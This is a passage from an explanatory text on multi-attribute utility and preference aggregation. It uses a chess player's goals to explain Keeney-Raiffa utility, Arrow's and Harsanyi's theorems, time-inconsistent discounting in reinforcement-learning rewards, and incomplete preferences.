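Keeney (1971) introduced a weaker condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. Money is utility independent of reputation if the player's choices among gambles on money alone are the same at every fixed level of reputation. For example, if she prefers a sure $5,000 to an even chance of $2,000 or $10,000 when fans admire her, she also prefers the sure $5,000 when she is in disgrace. Her attitude to financial risk is the same in both situations, although money may matter more to her in one than in the other.

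When this holds in both directions, her utility function has a form that Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, made standard:

U = a·u(x) + b·v(y) + (1 − a − b)·u(x)·v(y)

In this formula, x is money and y is reputation. The function u scores money from 0 for the worst amount under consideration to 1 for the best, and v does the same for reputation. U runs from 0 for "poor and disgraced" to 1 for "rich and admired". The utility of being rich and disgraced is a, and the utility of being poor and admired is b.

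The formula follows from the corners. If she is poor, improving her reputation from worst to best raises her utility from 0 to b, so her utility is b·v(y). If she is rich, the same improvement raises it from a to 1, so her utility is a + (1 − a)·v(y). For any amount of money in between, utility independence puts her a fraction u(x) of the way from the poor value to the rich one:

U = [1 − u(x)]·b·v(y) + u(x)·[a + (1 − a)·v(y)]

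Multiplying this out gives Keeney and Raiffa's form. If a and b add up to 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive.

Together has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 whatever a and b are, while Apart has an expected utility of (a + b)/2. Three players might therefore choose differently:

| Player | a and b | Together | Apart | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values add up | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | indifferent |
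| Wants both | 0.3 each | 0.5 | 0.3 | Together |
| Wants at least one | 0.7 each | 0.5 | 0.7 | Apart |

For the player who wants both wealth and admiration, wealth adds 0.3 to her utility if she is in disgrace but 0.7 if fans admire her, raising it from 0.3 to 1. The player who wants at least one of them gets 0.7 from either alone and only another 0.3 from having both. Both preferences are consistent with the axioms.

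Choices among sure outcomes would not have revealed that these players lack additive utility functions. With a = b = 0.3, Keeney and Raiffa's form is equivalent to

0.09 + 0.4·U = (0.3 + 0.4·u)(0.3 + 0.4·v)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so log(0.3 + 0.4·u) + log(0.3 + 0.4·v) ranks sure outcomes in the same order as U. This additive function works for choices without risk. But taking logarithms changes the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes, so averaging these values would predict indifference between Together and Apart. A player's trade-offs among sure outcomes therefore aren't enough to predict how she will choose between gambles.

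A formula with an interaction term may also fit well within one range but give absurd answers outside it. In the same example, an increase in u raises U at a rate of 0.3 + 0.4·v. If her reputation fell so far below the supposed worst level that v reached −1, the rate would be −0.1, and more money would make her worse off. Fishburn and Keeney (1975) proved more generally that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either the function is additive or preferences over some attribute reverse somewhere.

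The bribery calculation assumed additive utility, because it gave the bribe the same value whether or not the organizers exposed the player. Suppose money is worth half as much to her if she is exposed. Throwing the game is then worth 0.9 × b + 0.1 × (0.5 × b − 20) = 0.95 × b − 2, so the bribe has to be worth more than about 8.4, instead of 8, to beat the 6 she expects from trying to win. The correction is small because exposure is unlikely. If exposure were certain, the additive calculation would value the bribe at twice what it is worth to her.

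### Why a weight needs a range

The numbers a and b measure how much she values a change in money and reputation from the worst level under consideration to the best, rather than how important money and reputation are to her in general. Decision analysts call them swing weights for this reason.

Suppose her utility is additive, every extra dollar is worth the same to her, and the prizes run from $2,000 to $10,000. If she gives money and reputation a weight of 0.5 each, then an extra $8,000 is worth as much to her as moving from the worst reputation to the best. She is therefore indifferent between $10,000 with the worst reputation and $2,000 with the best, since both have a utility of 0.5.

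Now a sponsor raises the top prize to $18,000, which puts $10,000 only halfway up the new range. If she keeps the old weights, the utility of $10,000 with the worst reputation falls to 0.25, while that of $2,000 with the best reputation stays at 0.5. She now seems to strongly prefer reputation, although the only change is to a prize that neither outcome includes. Because the range of money has doubled, the weight on money relative to reputation must also double. With weights of ⅔ for money and ⅓ for reputation, both outcomes have a utility of ⅓ and she is indifferent again.

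A question such as "How important is money to you, compared with reputation?" therefore has no usable answer. It is better to ask her to imagine the worst level of everything and say which attribute she would most like to raise to its best level. If she picks money, the analyst gives that change 100 points and asks how many points the change in reputation deserves. An answer of 50 gives weights of ⅔ and ⅓. *Separability* does without separate weights and builds them into the values, so that V₃(praise) already reflects how much praise matters compared with money. The ruler method does the same. (Whole goals need a common scale too, a problem that returns with John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utility functions.)

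### Counting the same thing twice

The attributes on the list must be things the player wants for their own sake. Suppose she wants a good reputation only because organizers pay popular players to appear. She can take $6,000 now and keep a reputation that will bring her $3,000 in appearance fees, or take $10,000 now and get no further invitations. She cares only about money, so she should compare the totals, $9,000 and $10,000, and take the $10,000.

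An analyst who sees that she worries about her reputation might add it as a separate attribute worth $3,000. If he also counts the fees as income, he counts the same $3,000 twice, once as reputation and once as money. The first option then comes to $12,000 and looks better.

To find out whether reputation should be listed separately, he can ask how much she would pay for it if the fees were the same either way. If she would pay nothing, she values it only as a means to money. If she would pay $500, he should add $500 to the first option, which brings it to $9,500, still less than the alternative. The same applies to winning, which a player may want for the prize, the title and the praise. If the list already includes money and reputation, the value of winning should cover only what it is worth to her apart from those.

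The value of a means also depends on beliefs in a way that the value of an end does not. If she learns that organizers have stopped paying appearance fees, a reputation she wanted only for the fees becomes worthless to her, while one she wanted for itself keeps its value. *Separability* makes a similar distinction with rent. A tenant who can afford £600 a month likes paying £300, other things being equal, but may not like the prospect of a £300 flat, because she expects something to be wrong with it. Her suspicion belongs in the probability that the flat is small or badly located. If the analyst also lowers the value of cheap rent, he counts the drawback twice.

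### The player who would never sell her honor

Everything so far assumes that enough of one attribute can make up for a loss of another. Some people deny that this is true of honor. Suppose a player prefers any outcome with more honor to any outcome with less, whatever the money, and considers money only when honor is equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, gives the example of a prisoner of war who will not reveal vital information under any torture.

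Such a player has a complete and transitive ranking, unlike someone who cannot compare honor with money at all. But Debreu proved in 1954 that if honor and money both vary continuously, no function that assigns real numbers to outcomes can represent her ranking.

1. Suppose there were such a function, U. For every level of honor h, she prefers h with $1 to h with nothing, so U(h, $1) is greater than U(h, $0).
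2. Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. For each h, choose a fraction between U(h, $0) and U(h, $1).
3. If k is a higher level of honor than h, she prefers k with nothing to h with $1. The whole interval for k therefore lies above the whole interval for h, and the two levels have different fractions.
4. Every level of honor now has a fraction of its own. But it is possible to put all the fractions in one endless list, and, as Georg Cantor proved, impossible to do so with all the points on a continuous scale. There are not enough fractions, so U cannot exist.

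Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain the difficulty a little misleadingly when they say that such an agent has too many indifference curves for the real numbers. Each of her indifference curves is a single point, and a plane has exactly as many points as a line. Every outcome can therefore have its own number, but there is no way to assign the numbers so that the outcomes she prefers always get higher ones.

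She violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom when she applies the same priority to gambles. She ranks honor with $10,000 above honor with nothing, and honor with nothing above dishonor with $10,000. No gamble between the best and the worst of these is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Any chance of dishonor makes the gamble worse than the middle outcome, and a gamble with no chance of dishonor is just the best outcome, which she prefers to the middle one.

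She can still satisfy the other three axioms. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* describes how to represent preferences like hers with an ordered list of utilities rather than a single number. She compares the expected value of honor first and uses the expected value of money only to break ties. Rizza shows that even the continuous case has a utility function with values outside the real numbers. The proof therefore rules out a real-valued utility function for her, but not these other representations.

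It is hard to call her irrational, because her preferences contain no cycle for a money pump to exploit and she always knows which option she prefers. Fishburn's 1970 book separates axioms that express consistency from those that mainly provide structure or simplify, and continuity seems closer to the second kind.

However, her preferences require her to give up any fortune to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of dishonor. Almost everything she does affects that risk slightly, so money would hardly ever influence her choices. Few people who say their honor is not for sale behave this way.

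Most of them probably have more ordinary preferences, which a single utility function can represent. Suppose honor is either intact (h = 1) or lost (h = 0), and m is money in units of $10,000. Adapting an example from Fishburn's 1968 survey, let

U = 100·h + m/(1 + m)

The money term never reaches 1, however rich she becomes, so no sum can compensate her for the sure loss of her honor. Debreu's proof does not apply, because honor has only two levels. But she accepts small risks to her honor. If she has no money, gaining $10,000 adds 0.5 to her utility, so she will take it as long as the chance of losing her honor is below 0.5 percent.

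If a player refuses every bribe, however large, when taking it would certainly dishonor her, her refusals fit this function and lexicographic preferences equally well. An observer can tell the two apart only by offering her money to accept a very small risk of dishonor.

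## Do several goals always add up to one ranking?

So far the chess player has been able to rank whole outcomes, and the problem was to split her ranking into separate values for the result, the money and her reputation. She may also face the reverse problem, where she knows how her options compare on each goal but still has to build an overall ranking.

Three tournaments in the same week have invited her. Each pays a fixed fee, and for each she has estimated her chance of winning and the share of fans who would approve of her afterwards.

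| Tournament | Chance of winning | Fee | Fans' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus | 60% | $2,000 | 60% |
| Bergen | 40% | $10,000 | 40% |
| Cork | 20% | $6,000 | 80% |

A simple rule is to compare two tournaments at a time and prefer the one that does better on most goals. Aarhus then beats Bergen because it offers a better chance of winning and more approval. Bergen beats Cork on the chance of winning and the fee. But Cork beats Aarhus on the fee and approval. Every tournament loses to another by two goals to one, so none is best, and her preferences form a cycle that someone could exploit with a money pump.

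The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. Each voter's ranking is consistent, as each goal's is here, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined by majority.

If she compares two tournaments and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons decides where she plays, because the tournament she leaves out of the first comparison always wins. She ends up in Cork if she starts with Aarhus and Bergen, in Aarhus if she starts with Bergen and Cork, and in Bergen if she starts with Aarhus and Cork.

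Cycles can occur even when a larger majority is required. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider calling one option better than another when it wins in eleven of twelve equally important respects. This rule can produce a cycle among twelve options, despite its strong intuitive appeal.

### May's marriage candidates

Some people seem to choose by counting attributes. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) predicted that preferences based on many criteria would form cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an experiment in which May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

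| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

As with the tournaments, counting attributes favors A over B, B over C, and C over A. Seventeen students made these choices, and none produced the opposite cycle. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

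If the cycles were careless mistakes, equally likely to run in either direction, the chance that all 17 would run the same way would be about 1 in 65,000. Mistakes might favor one direction, though, because a student who ranks the candidates by intelligence but slips when comparing A with C produces the same cycle. A and C are the furthest apart in that ranking, so that slip should be rare. Counting attributes is still the better explanation for most of the 17.

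May concluded that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. The experiment only weakly supports so broad a claim, because the choices were hypothetical and nearly three quarters of the students did not cycle. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and found that models with transitive preferences explained the choices better than models that allow cycles. People can also trade one attribute against another, and according to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, people are more inclined to do so once they notice that they are in a cycle.

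### Arrow's theorem for one agent

Majority rule might simply be a bad rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered all possible rules at once, in a theorem of 1951 about combining the rankings of different people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), May reinterpreted the theorem for the criteria of a single person. In this version, a rule starts from each goal's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produces an overall ranking. Arrow's five conditions then become:

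- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer however the goals rank the options. There are 13 ways to rank three options, counting ties, so with three goals the rule must cover 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
- **Ordering.** The answer is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every goal ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No goal is a dictator, meaning a goal that the overall ranking follows whenever it ranks one option above another, whatever the other goals favor.
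- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each goal ranks those two. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.)

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The tournaments show why. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship, and the result and money together always prevail when they agree, as they do under majority rule. Both favor Bergen over Cork, so Bergen ranks above Cork overall. That leaves two possibilities for Aarhus:

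- If Aarhus ranks above Cork, the result has prevailed alone, since money and reputation both favor Cork.
- If Aarhus does not rank above Cork, it must rank below Bergen. Money has then prevailed alone, since the result and reputation both favor Aarhus over Bergen.

In either case, the combined ranking follows one goal against the other two. Suppose that goal is the result. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the combined ranking then follows it whenever the three goals rank Aarhus and Cork this way, whatever other options are available.

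The result also decides how other pairs are ranked. Suppose every goal ranks a fourth tournament, Dublin, below Cork. The overall ranking puts Aarhus above Cork and Cork above Dublin, so it must put Aarhus above Dublin, even if money and reputation both rank Dublin above Aarhus. Repeating such steps shows that the result decides every pair, which makes it a dictator.

The argument also works without starting from majority rule. Under the Pareto condition, when all the goals agree on how to rank two options, the combined ranking must match. By the same reasoning, any group of goals that can settle the ranking by agreeing can be narrowed until a single goal settles it alone.

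### Which conditions should one agent accept?

The Pareto condition is the hardest to reject. If Aarhus is better for every goal the player has, she has no reason to prefer Bergen. If she prefers Bergen anyway, a goal is probably missing from the list of her goals.

Some theorists would give up the ordering condition. The economist James Buchanan's objection to Arrow, that a group shouldn't be expected to be rational in the way an individual is, doesn't apply here because the ranking belongs to an individual. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that transitivity is a powerful requirement but can sometimes be outweighed. *Voting paradox with a single voter* reaches a similar conclusion about risky options, where A can be likelier to turn out better than B, B than C, and C than A.

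Consider three gambles on one roll of a die:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Second | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Third | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

Three gambles can be set up so that the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, even though each gives a one-in-three chance of each of the same three sums. An agent who cares only about what she receives has no reason to prefer any of them. The fault seems to lie in the rule of preferring whichever gamble is likely to pay more, rather than in transitivity.

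Requiring transitivity only for strict preferences, and not for indifference, helps very little. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule meeting the other conditions then gives each goal in some group a veto. The overall ranking follows the group when its members agree, and never goes against any member. If all three of the player's goals belong to the group, she is indifferent between any two tournaments on which they conflict.

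Non-dictatorship protects people's right to a say in a group's ranking, but goals have no such right. The player who puts honor before everything has a dictator among her goals, yet her preferences are still consistent. The condition matters to an agent only if she wants several of her goals to do more than break ties.

The philosopher Susan Hurley rejected unrestricted domain. A voting rule has to handle any ballot, because a voter can rank the same candidates differently tomorrow. But a moral value, Hurley argued, can rank given options in only one way. Likewise, as long as Bergen pays $10,000, Cork $6,000 and Aarhus $2,000, ranking them by fee can only give that order. A rule for combining one mind's goals therefore has to work only for the rankings that mind actually has, not for all 2,197 combinations.

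Hurley's objection works for a single choice, but it is less helpful to a player who wants a policy, because next year's tournaments will offer many other combinations of fees and opponents.

Other versions of the theorem need only one set of rankings. They replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a requirement to treat two pairs of options alike whenever each goal ranks both pairs the same way. The player can reasonably reject this requirement, because she might give up 20 percentage points of her chance of winning for an extra $8,000 but not for an extra $8, even though money favors one option and the chance of winning favors the other in both cases.

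Sometimes the nature of the options rules out the combinations of rankings that produce cycles. Suppose the player is choosing a cautious, moderate or sharp opening. The cautious opening is best for the money and worst for her reputation, while the sharp one is the reverse, and the moderate one gives her the best chance of winning. Each goal is best served by one point on the scale from cautious to sharp, and less well served by openings further from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such rankings, majority rule never produces a cycle. The winner is the middle one of the rankings' top choices, which here is the moderate opening.

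The player has most reason to drop the condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repeat an example by Pearce in which four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y. Option x gives each of the four 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but only y would cure the fifth child's fatal illness. Comparing x and y with other possibilities, such as one of the first four dying, shows how little the extra toy matters even to the children who want it. The condition forbids using that comparison to rank x and y. It would also forbid the player from taking into account that one grave drawback outweighs four trivial advantages.

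Jean-Charles de Borda's voting method does use other options. With four tournaments, each gets 4 points for first place in a ranking, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. Suppose Bergen is first and Aarhus second on both money and reputation, while Aarhus is first and Bergen second on the result. Bergen wins by 11 points to 10. If strong players then enter the Bergen tournament and it drops to last on the result, Bergen has 9 points and Aarhus wins.

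Every goal still ranks Aarhus and Bergen in the same order as before, so the switch violates Arrow's condition, but it makes sense because her chances in Bergen have become much worse. Voters can abuse this method by ranking a rival candidate last when that isn't their real opinion, and Borda reportedly replied that it was intended for honest people. This is less of a problem for a single agent, because a ranking by fees, for example, involves no voter who could misreport it. However, places in a ranking are only a rough measure of how much better one option is than another.

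### When goals come with strengths

Scoring options on each goal can give more information than ranking them, but scores alone are not enough to produce one overall ranking. Amartya Sen showed that an impossibility result still holds when each voter has a full utility function, unless the utilities of different voters are comparable. Scores on different goals must likewise be comparable. Even grades such as "good", "fair" and "poor" help only if a good fee and a good reputation are equally good.

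In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem. He had a group of people in mind, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, also applies it to one individual's competing interests. It has four conditions:

- Each goal ranks lotteries by the expected value of its own utility function, Vᵢ.
- The agent as a whole ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function V.
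- The goals and the whole use the same probabilities.
- If every goal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. This is called Pareto indifference.

The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the goals' utilities, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁·V₁ + w₂·V₂ + … + wₖ·Vₖ

The third condition is hard for groups to meet because people disagree about probabilities. A single agent can meet it much more easily, since she can judge all her goals by the same beliefs.

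The proof has three steps.

1. Describe each lottery by a list of its expected utilities for the goals. If two lotteries have the same list, every goal is indifferent between them, and so is the agent. V therefore depends only on the list.
2. A coin toss between two lotteries has a list halfway between theirs, because each goal follows expected utility. For the same reason, its V is halfway between theirs.
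3. V is therefore a function of the list that always turns averages into averages. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

With two goals, the third step works like the earlier comparison of Together and Apart. A coin toss between meeting both goals and meeting neither has the same list as a toss between meeting only the first and only the second, so the agent must be indifferent and the values add up. (Peitler and Schlag note that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired.)

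The theorem allows negative weights. To make every weight positive, we can add the condition that the agent prefers an option that is better for one goal and no worse for the others.

Pareto indifference is the most important condition, but an agent can have good reasons to violate it. The player who wants to be both rich and admired prefers Together to Apart, although the two are equally good for each goal considered separately.

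Her utility function was 0.3·u + 0.3·v + 0.4·u·v, where u measures money and v reputation. If we count being both rich and admired as a third goal, with utility u·v, her utility is again a weighted sum of goals. A weighted sum of goals is therefore less restrictive than additive utility over attributes, because one goal can involve several attributes.

In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) gives a version of Harsanyi's theorem for agents that meet the Pareto condition only approximately. Suppose that whenever x is at least as good as y for every goal, the agent's utility for x is at most ε below her utility for y. Then her utility function is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum plus a constant.

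Without her third goal, the player who wants both has ε = 0.2, because her two gambles are worth 0.5 and 0.3 to her. The closest weighted sum is −0.1 + 0.5·u + 0.5·v. Here is how it compares with her true utilities:

| Outcome | True utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Poor and disgraced | 0 | −0.1 |
| Rich and disgraced | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Poor and admired | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rich and admired | 1 | 0.9 |

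Every error is exactly 0.1, or half of ε. The approximation is close, but it gives both gambles a value of 0.4, so it doesn't capture her preference between them. Small errors in utility can decide the choice between two options of similar value, but they matter little when one is far better.

### What fixes the weights?

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist, but not what they should be. Each goal's utility function has its own zero and unit, and the theorem doesn't determine how many units of money equal one unit of reputation.

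Suppose the player ignores reputation and gives equal weight to her chance of winning and her fee. If she measures the fee in thousands of dollars, Aarhus scores 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 and Bergen 0.4 + 10 = 10.4. If she measures it in hundreds of thousands, Aarhus scores 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.62 and Bergen 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Changing the units switches her choice from Bergen to Aarhus.

If she already has overall preferences, they determine the relative weights. Suppose she would give up at most $5,000 to raise her chance of winning by 20 percentage points. With the fee in thousands of dollars, if money has a weight of 1, winning must have a weight of 25, since 25 × 0.2 = 5. Aarhus then scores 25 × 0.6 + 2 = 17 and Bergen scores 25 × 0.4 + 10 = 20, so she prefers Bergen. If the fee is measured in a different unit, the weights change to match, and she still prefers Bergen.

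But this answer uses the ranking she was trying to build. If she has not yet decided how much money a better chance of winning is worth, she cannot work it out from her separate goals.

One proposal is to give every goal the same range. To fix the weights for a group, Peitler and Schlag add conditions to Harsanyi's theorem, including anonymity, which requires that it not matter which person has which preferences. They then relax either independence of irrelevant alternatives or another assumption they find in Arrow's theorem, that removing options from the menu never changes the ranking of the rest. Either way, the resulting rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds up the utilities. Depending on which assumption is relaxed, "worst" and "best" refer either to the options on the menu or to all the options possible in that setting.

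When we apply the menu version to goals, the player's cycle first becomes a tie. If each goal's utility rises linearly with the numbers in the table, each tournament scores 1 on one goal, 0.5 on another and 0 on the third, for a total of 1.5.

Now suppose Cork withdraws its invitation. Aarhus is better than Bergen for the result and for reputation, and Bergen is better for money, so Aarhus wins by 2 points to 1. With only two options, the rule gives 1 point to the better and 0 to the worse on each goal, which is the same as majority rule. When she chooses between two tournaments at a time, her choices therefore form the original cycle again. Her ranking is consistent within each set of options, but a trader who offers her one exchange at a time can still exploit her.

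She can avoid this by fixing the ranges once, for all the tournaments she might enter, but then she has to decide which tournaments count as possible. Including one with a huge fee would make the same $8,000 count for less, as with the sponsor's bigger top prize.

Anonymity is also less convincing for goals than for people. It expresses impartiality between people, who each have a claim to equal treatment. The player has no such reason to weigh her wishes for money and for winning equally, and she may care more about one than the other.

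### Goals that differ in patience

Time adds another difficulty, even for an agent who has settled her weights. Suppose the player can spend an upcoming free day playing fast games with friends or studying endgames. On the day itself, playing is worth 10 to her and studying 6. For each day she has to wait, she multiplies the value of playing by 0.5 and the value of studying by 0.9.

| Days ahead | Playing | Studying |
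|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.86 |

Someone plans to study in two days, but when the day comes she plays games instead. She might pay a trainer a small deposit to make sure she studies, and then pay a cancellation fee to get out of it. She would have paid twice for games she could have played for free.

Either goal by itself would produce consistent choices. If an agent discounts everything at one fixed rate, a day's wait multiplies all values by the same number, so their order never changes. The reversal comes from adding up goals that are discounted at different rates.

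Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's conditions, which requires the agent to rank tomorrow's options the same way today as she will tomorrow. If the goals can have different discount rates and every goal has some influence, no overall preference meets all the conditions. Roughly, the agent must discount at the rate for fun when a choice matters only for fun, and at the rate for study when it matters only for study, but the conditions allow her only one rate.

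In Pitis's own example, an agent chooses every day between play, worth 0.5 and discounted by 0.5 a day, and work, worth 0.3 and discounted by 0.9. These are the values of four plans on the first day:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow, by the same calculation, the best plan will be to play for one more day, and so on every day. An agent that follows the best plan each morning therefore plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

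The solution is to carry the discounting forward into the weights. After the first day, play keeps a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again and then always working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. Likewise, the chess player would still study on her free day if she kept the weights of two days earlier, because studying would still be worth more, 4.86 to 2.5.

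This matters for reinforcement learning, a method that trains an artificial agent with numerical rewards for its actions. The rewards are usually Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current situation and action. With the new weights, however, a day of play earns 0.5 on the first day and 0.25 on the second, although only the past has changed. Pitis concludes that a consistent agent whose goals differ in patience needs rewards that depend on its history. The agent only has to keep track of one running weight for each goal, not its whole history.

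The drawback of consistency is that the preferences of the first day determine all later ones. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3 percent of the weight on work, so the agent plays once and then never again. Pitis considers this a strong argument against following a dynamically consistent plan over a long period, and proposes either resetting the weights at intervals or letting them drift back gradually. Valued on the first day, playing once and then working for 30 days is already better than working every day, whatever happens afterwards, so the agent does not need to follow its first plan forever.

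Peitler and Schlag treat a person's successive selves as separate individuals and add up their utilities. The available options set the range of each self's utility. If no self cares about the past, the rule favors consumption that rises over time, because earlier selves can look forward to later pleasures but later selves gain nothing from past pleasures.

A third option is to discount every goal at the same rate, which removes the conflict. But this would change or overrule how much the player values tomorrow's fun, rather than combine the goals she has.

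### What a single reward function can express

Even with equal discount rates, a single reward function is limited in how it can combine goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents with several reward functions and ask when one function can replace them. They compare rankings of policies, where a policy tells the agent what to do in each situation. They prove that one Markovian reward function can reproduce a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Apart from special cases in which the goals don't really compete, this excludes several natural rules:

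- Put one goal first, and use the next only to break ties.
- Rank policies by the goal on which they do worst.
- Set a threshold for each goal, and count how many a policy reaches.
- Maximize one goal, provided that another reaches a minimum.

The second rule can produce a ranking that no weighted sum can. Suppose one policy earns 10 for money and 0 for reputation, and another earns 0 for money and 10 for reputation. The rule treats them as equally good because each has a worst score of 0. But it ranks a coin toss between them above both, because the toss has an expected score of 5 on each goal. Under any weighted sum, the value of the toss is the average of the two policies' values, so it can't be higher than both.

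The theorem is about ranking all policies, and making one particular policy come out best is much easier. Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some Markovian reward function makes that policy the best. They care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the rewards also have to rank imperfect policies correctly.

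These limits apply to rewards that add up step by step. A utility function over complete outcomes can represent some preferences that such rewards cannot. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that prefers a reliable total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected total, 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected reward must take it. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total prefers the sure 5, because its utility is about 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is about 1.66.

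A utility function can also reward balance. If the chess player's utility for a whole season is the smaller of her totals for money and reputation, she prefers a season with 1 of each to the coin toss, which always leaves her with either no money or no reputation. She then maximizes the expected value of one function, but it is no longer a weighted sum of money and reputation, because she now values balance in itself.

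## Must an agent settle every trade-off between its goals?

To weigh one goal against another, the chess player has to know how much of one she would give up for the other. She may not know, even after thinking hard. The completeness axiom does not allow this, since it requires her to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes his remark and proposes doing without the axiom.

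Suppose an agent can have either the national title or $1 million, and she prefers neither to the other. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to the money. If she considers the title and $1 million equally good, she should prefer $1,000,001 to the title. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap between the original options, which means she prefers neither and doesn't consider them equally good.

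If she has to choose, she can do so without settling the trade-off. She might toss a coin, take the title, and still be unmoved by an extra dollar the next time.

Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that relabeling all of a perfectly consistent agent's indifferences as gaps would not change her choices or make her easier to exploit. The distinction between gaps and indifference matters in practice only because a gap remains when one option is slightly improved, so Gustafsson makes this part of the definition of a gap.

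Gaps in an agent's preferences also make utility harder to measure with gambles. The player was indifferent between a certain Draw and a ¾ chance of Win, which gave Draw a utility of 0.75. A less decided player might prefer the Draw when the chance of Win is below 0.7, prefer the gamble when it is above 0.8, and have no preference in between. Every utility for Draw from 0.7 to 0.8 then fits her preferences about equally well.

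### Several utility functions for one agent

We can keep all of these numbers instead of picking one. In the expected multi-utility model, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok introduced in 2004, an agent has a set of utility functions. Under the definition in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), she ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. When two functions rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, she reserves judgment. If the set contains only one function, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

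Suppose the title scores 10 for the result, each $100,000 scores 1 for money, and the player thinks money deserves a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to the result. These are the utilities at the two extremes:

| Outcome | Money weighted 0.6 | Money weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 4 | 6 |
| $1 million | 6 | 4 |
| $1.1 million | 6.6 | 4.4 |

Both functions rank $1.1 million above $1 million, so she prefers it. But one function ranks the title above both sums and the other ranks it below both, so an extra $100,000 still leaves her undecided between the money and the title. She prefers the money once it exceeds $1.5 million, and the title once the money falls below about $667,000. The weights between 0.4 and 0.6 don't change these preferences, because an option favored at both extremes is also favored at every weight between them.

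Allowing an incomplete ranking also offers a way around Arrow's theorem. Suppose the player ranks one tournament above another only when it is worse for none of her goals and better for at least one. Her ranking is then transitive, has no dictator and meets Arrow's other conditions, but it is incomplete. She has no ranking of Aarhus, Bergen and Cork at all, because her goals conflict over every pair.

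An agent that prefers neither of two options may still have to choose one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a choice in two stages. A person first rules out every option she likes less than some other, then picks from the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. Researchers who only ask people which of two options they would take can easily mistake such a pick for a preference.

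A group's preferences can also have gaps. Suppose some members prefer policy A to policy B, and the others can't compare them. The ordinary Pareto condition doesn't apply, but all the members agree that B is not at least as good as A. Kurata and Nakamura require the group to agree too. Under a mild assumption, they prove that for every combination of the members' utility functions, the group's own set must include some weighted sum of the functions in that combination. Together with the Pareto condition, this means that if all the members have the same incomplete preferences, the group must have exactly those preferences. The same would be true of a player whose goals are all unsettled in the same way.

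The multi-utility model drops completeness but keeps transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found violations of both in the same experimental choices, so the model may still assume more consistency than real people show.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

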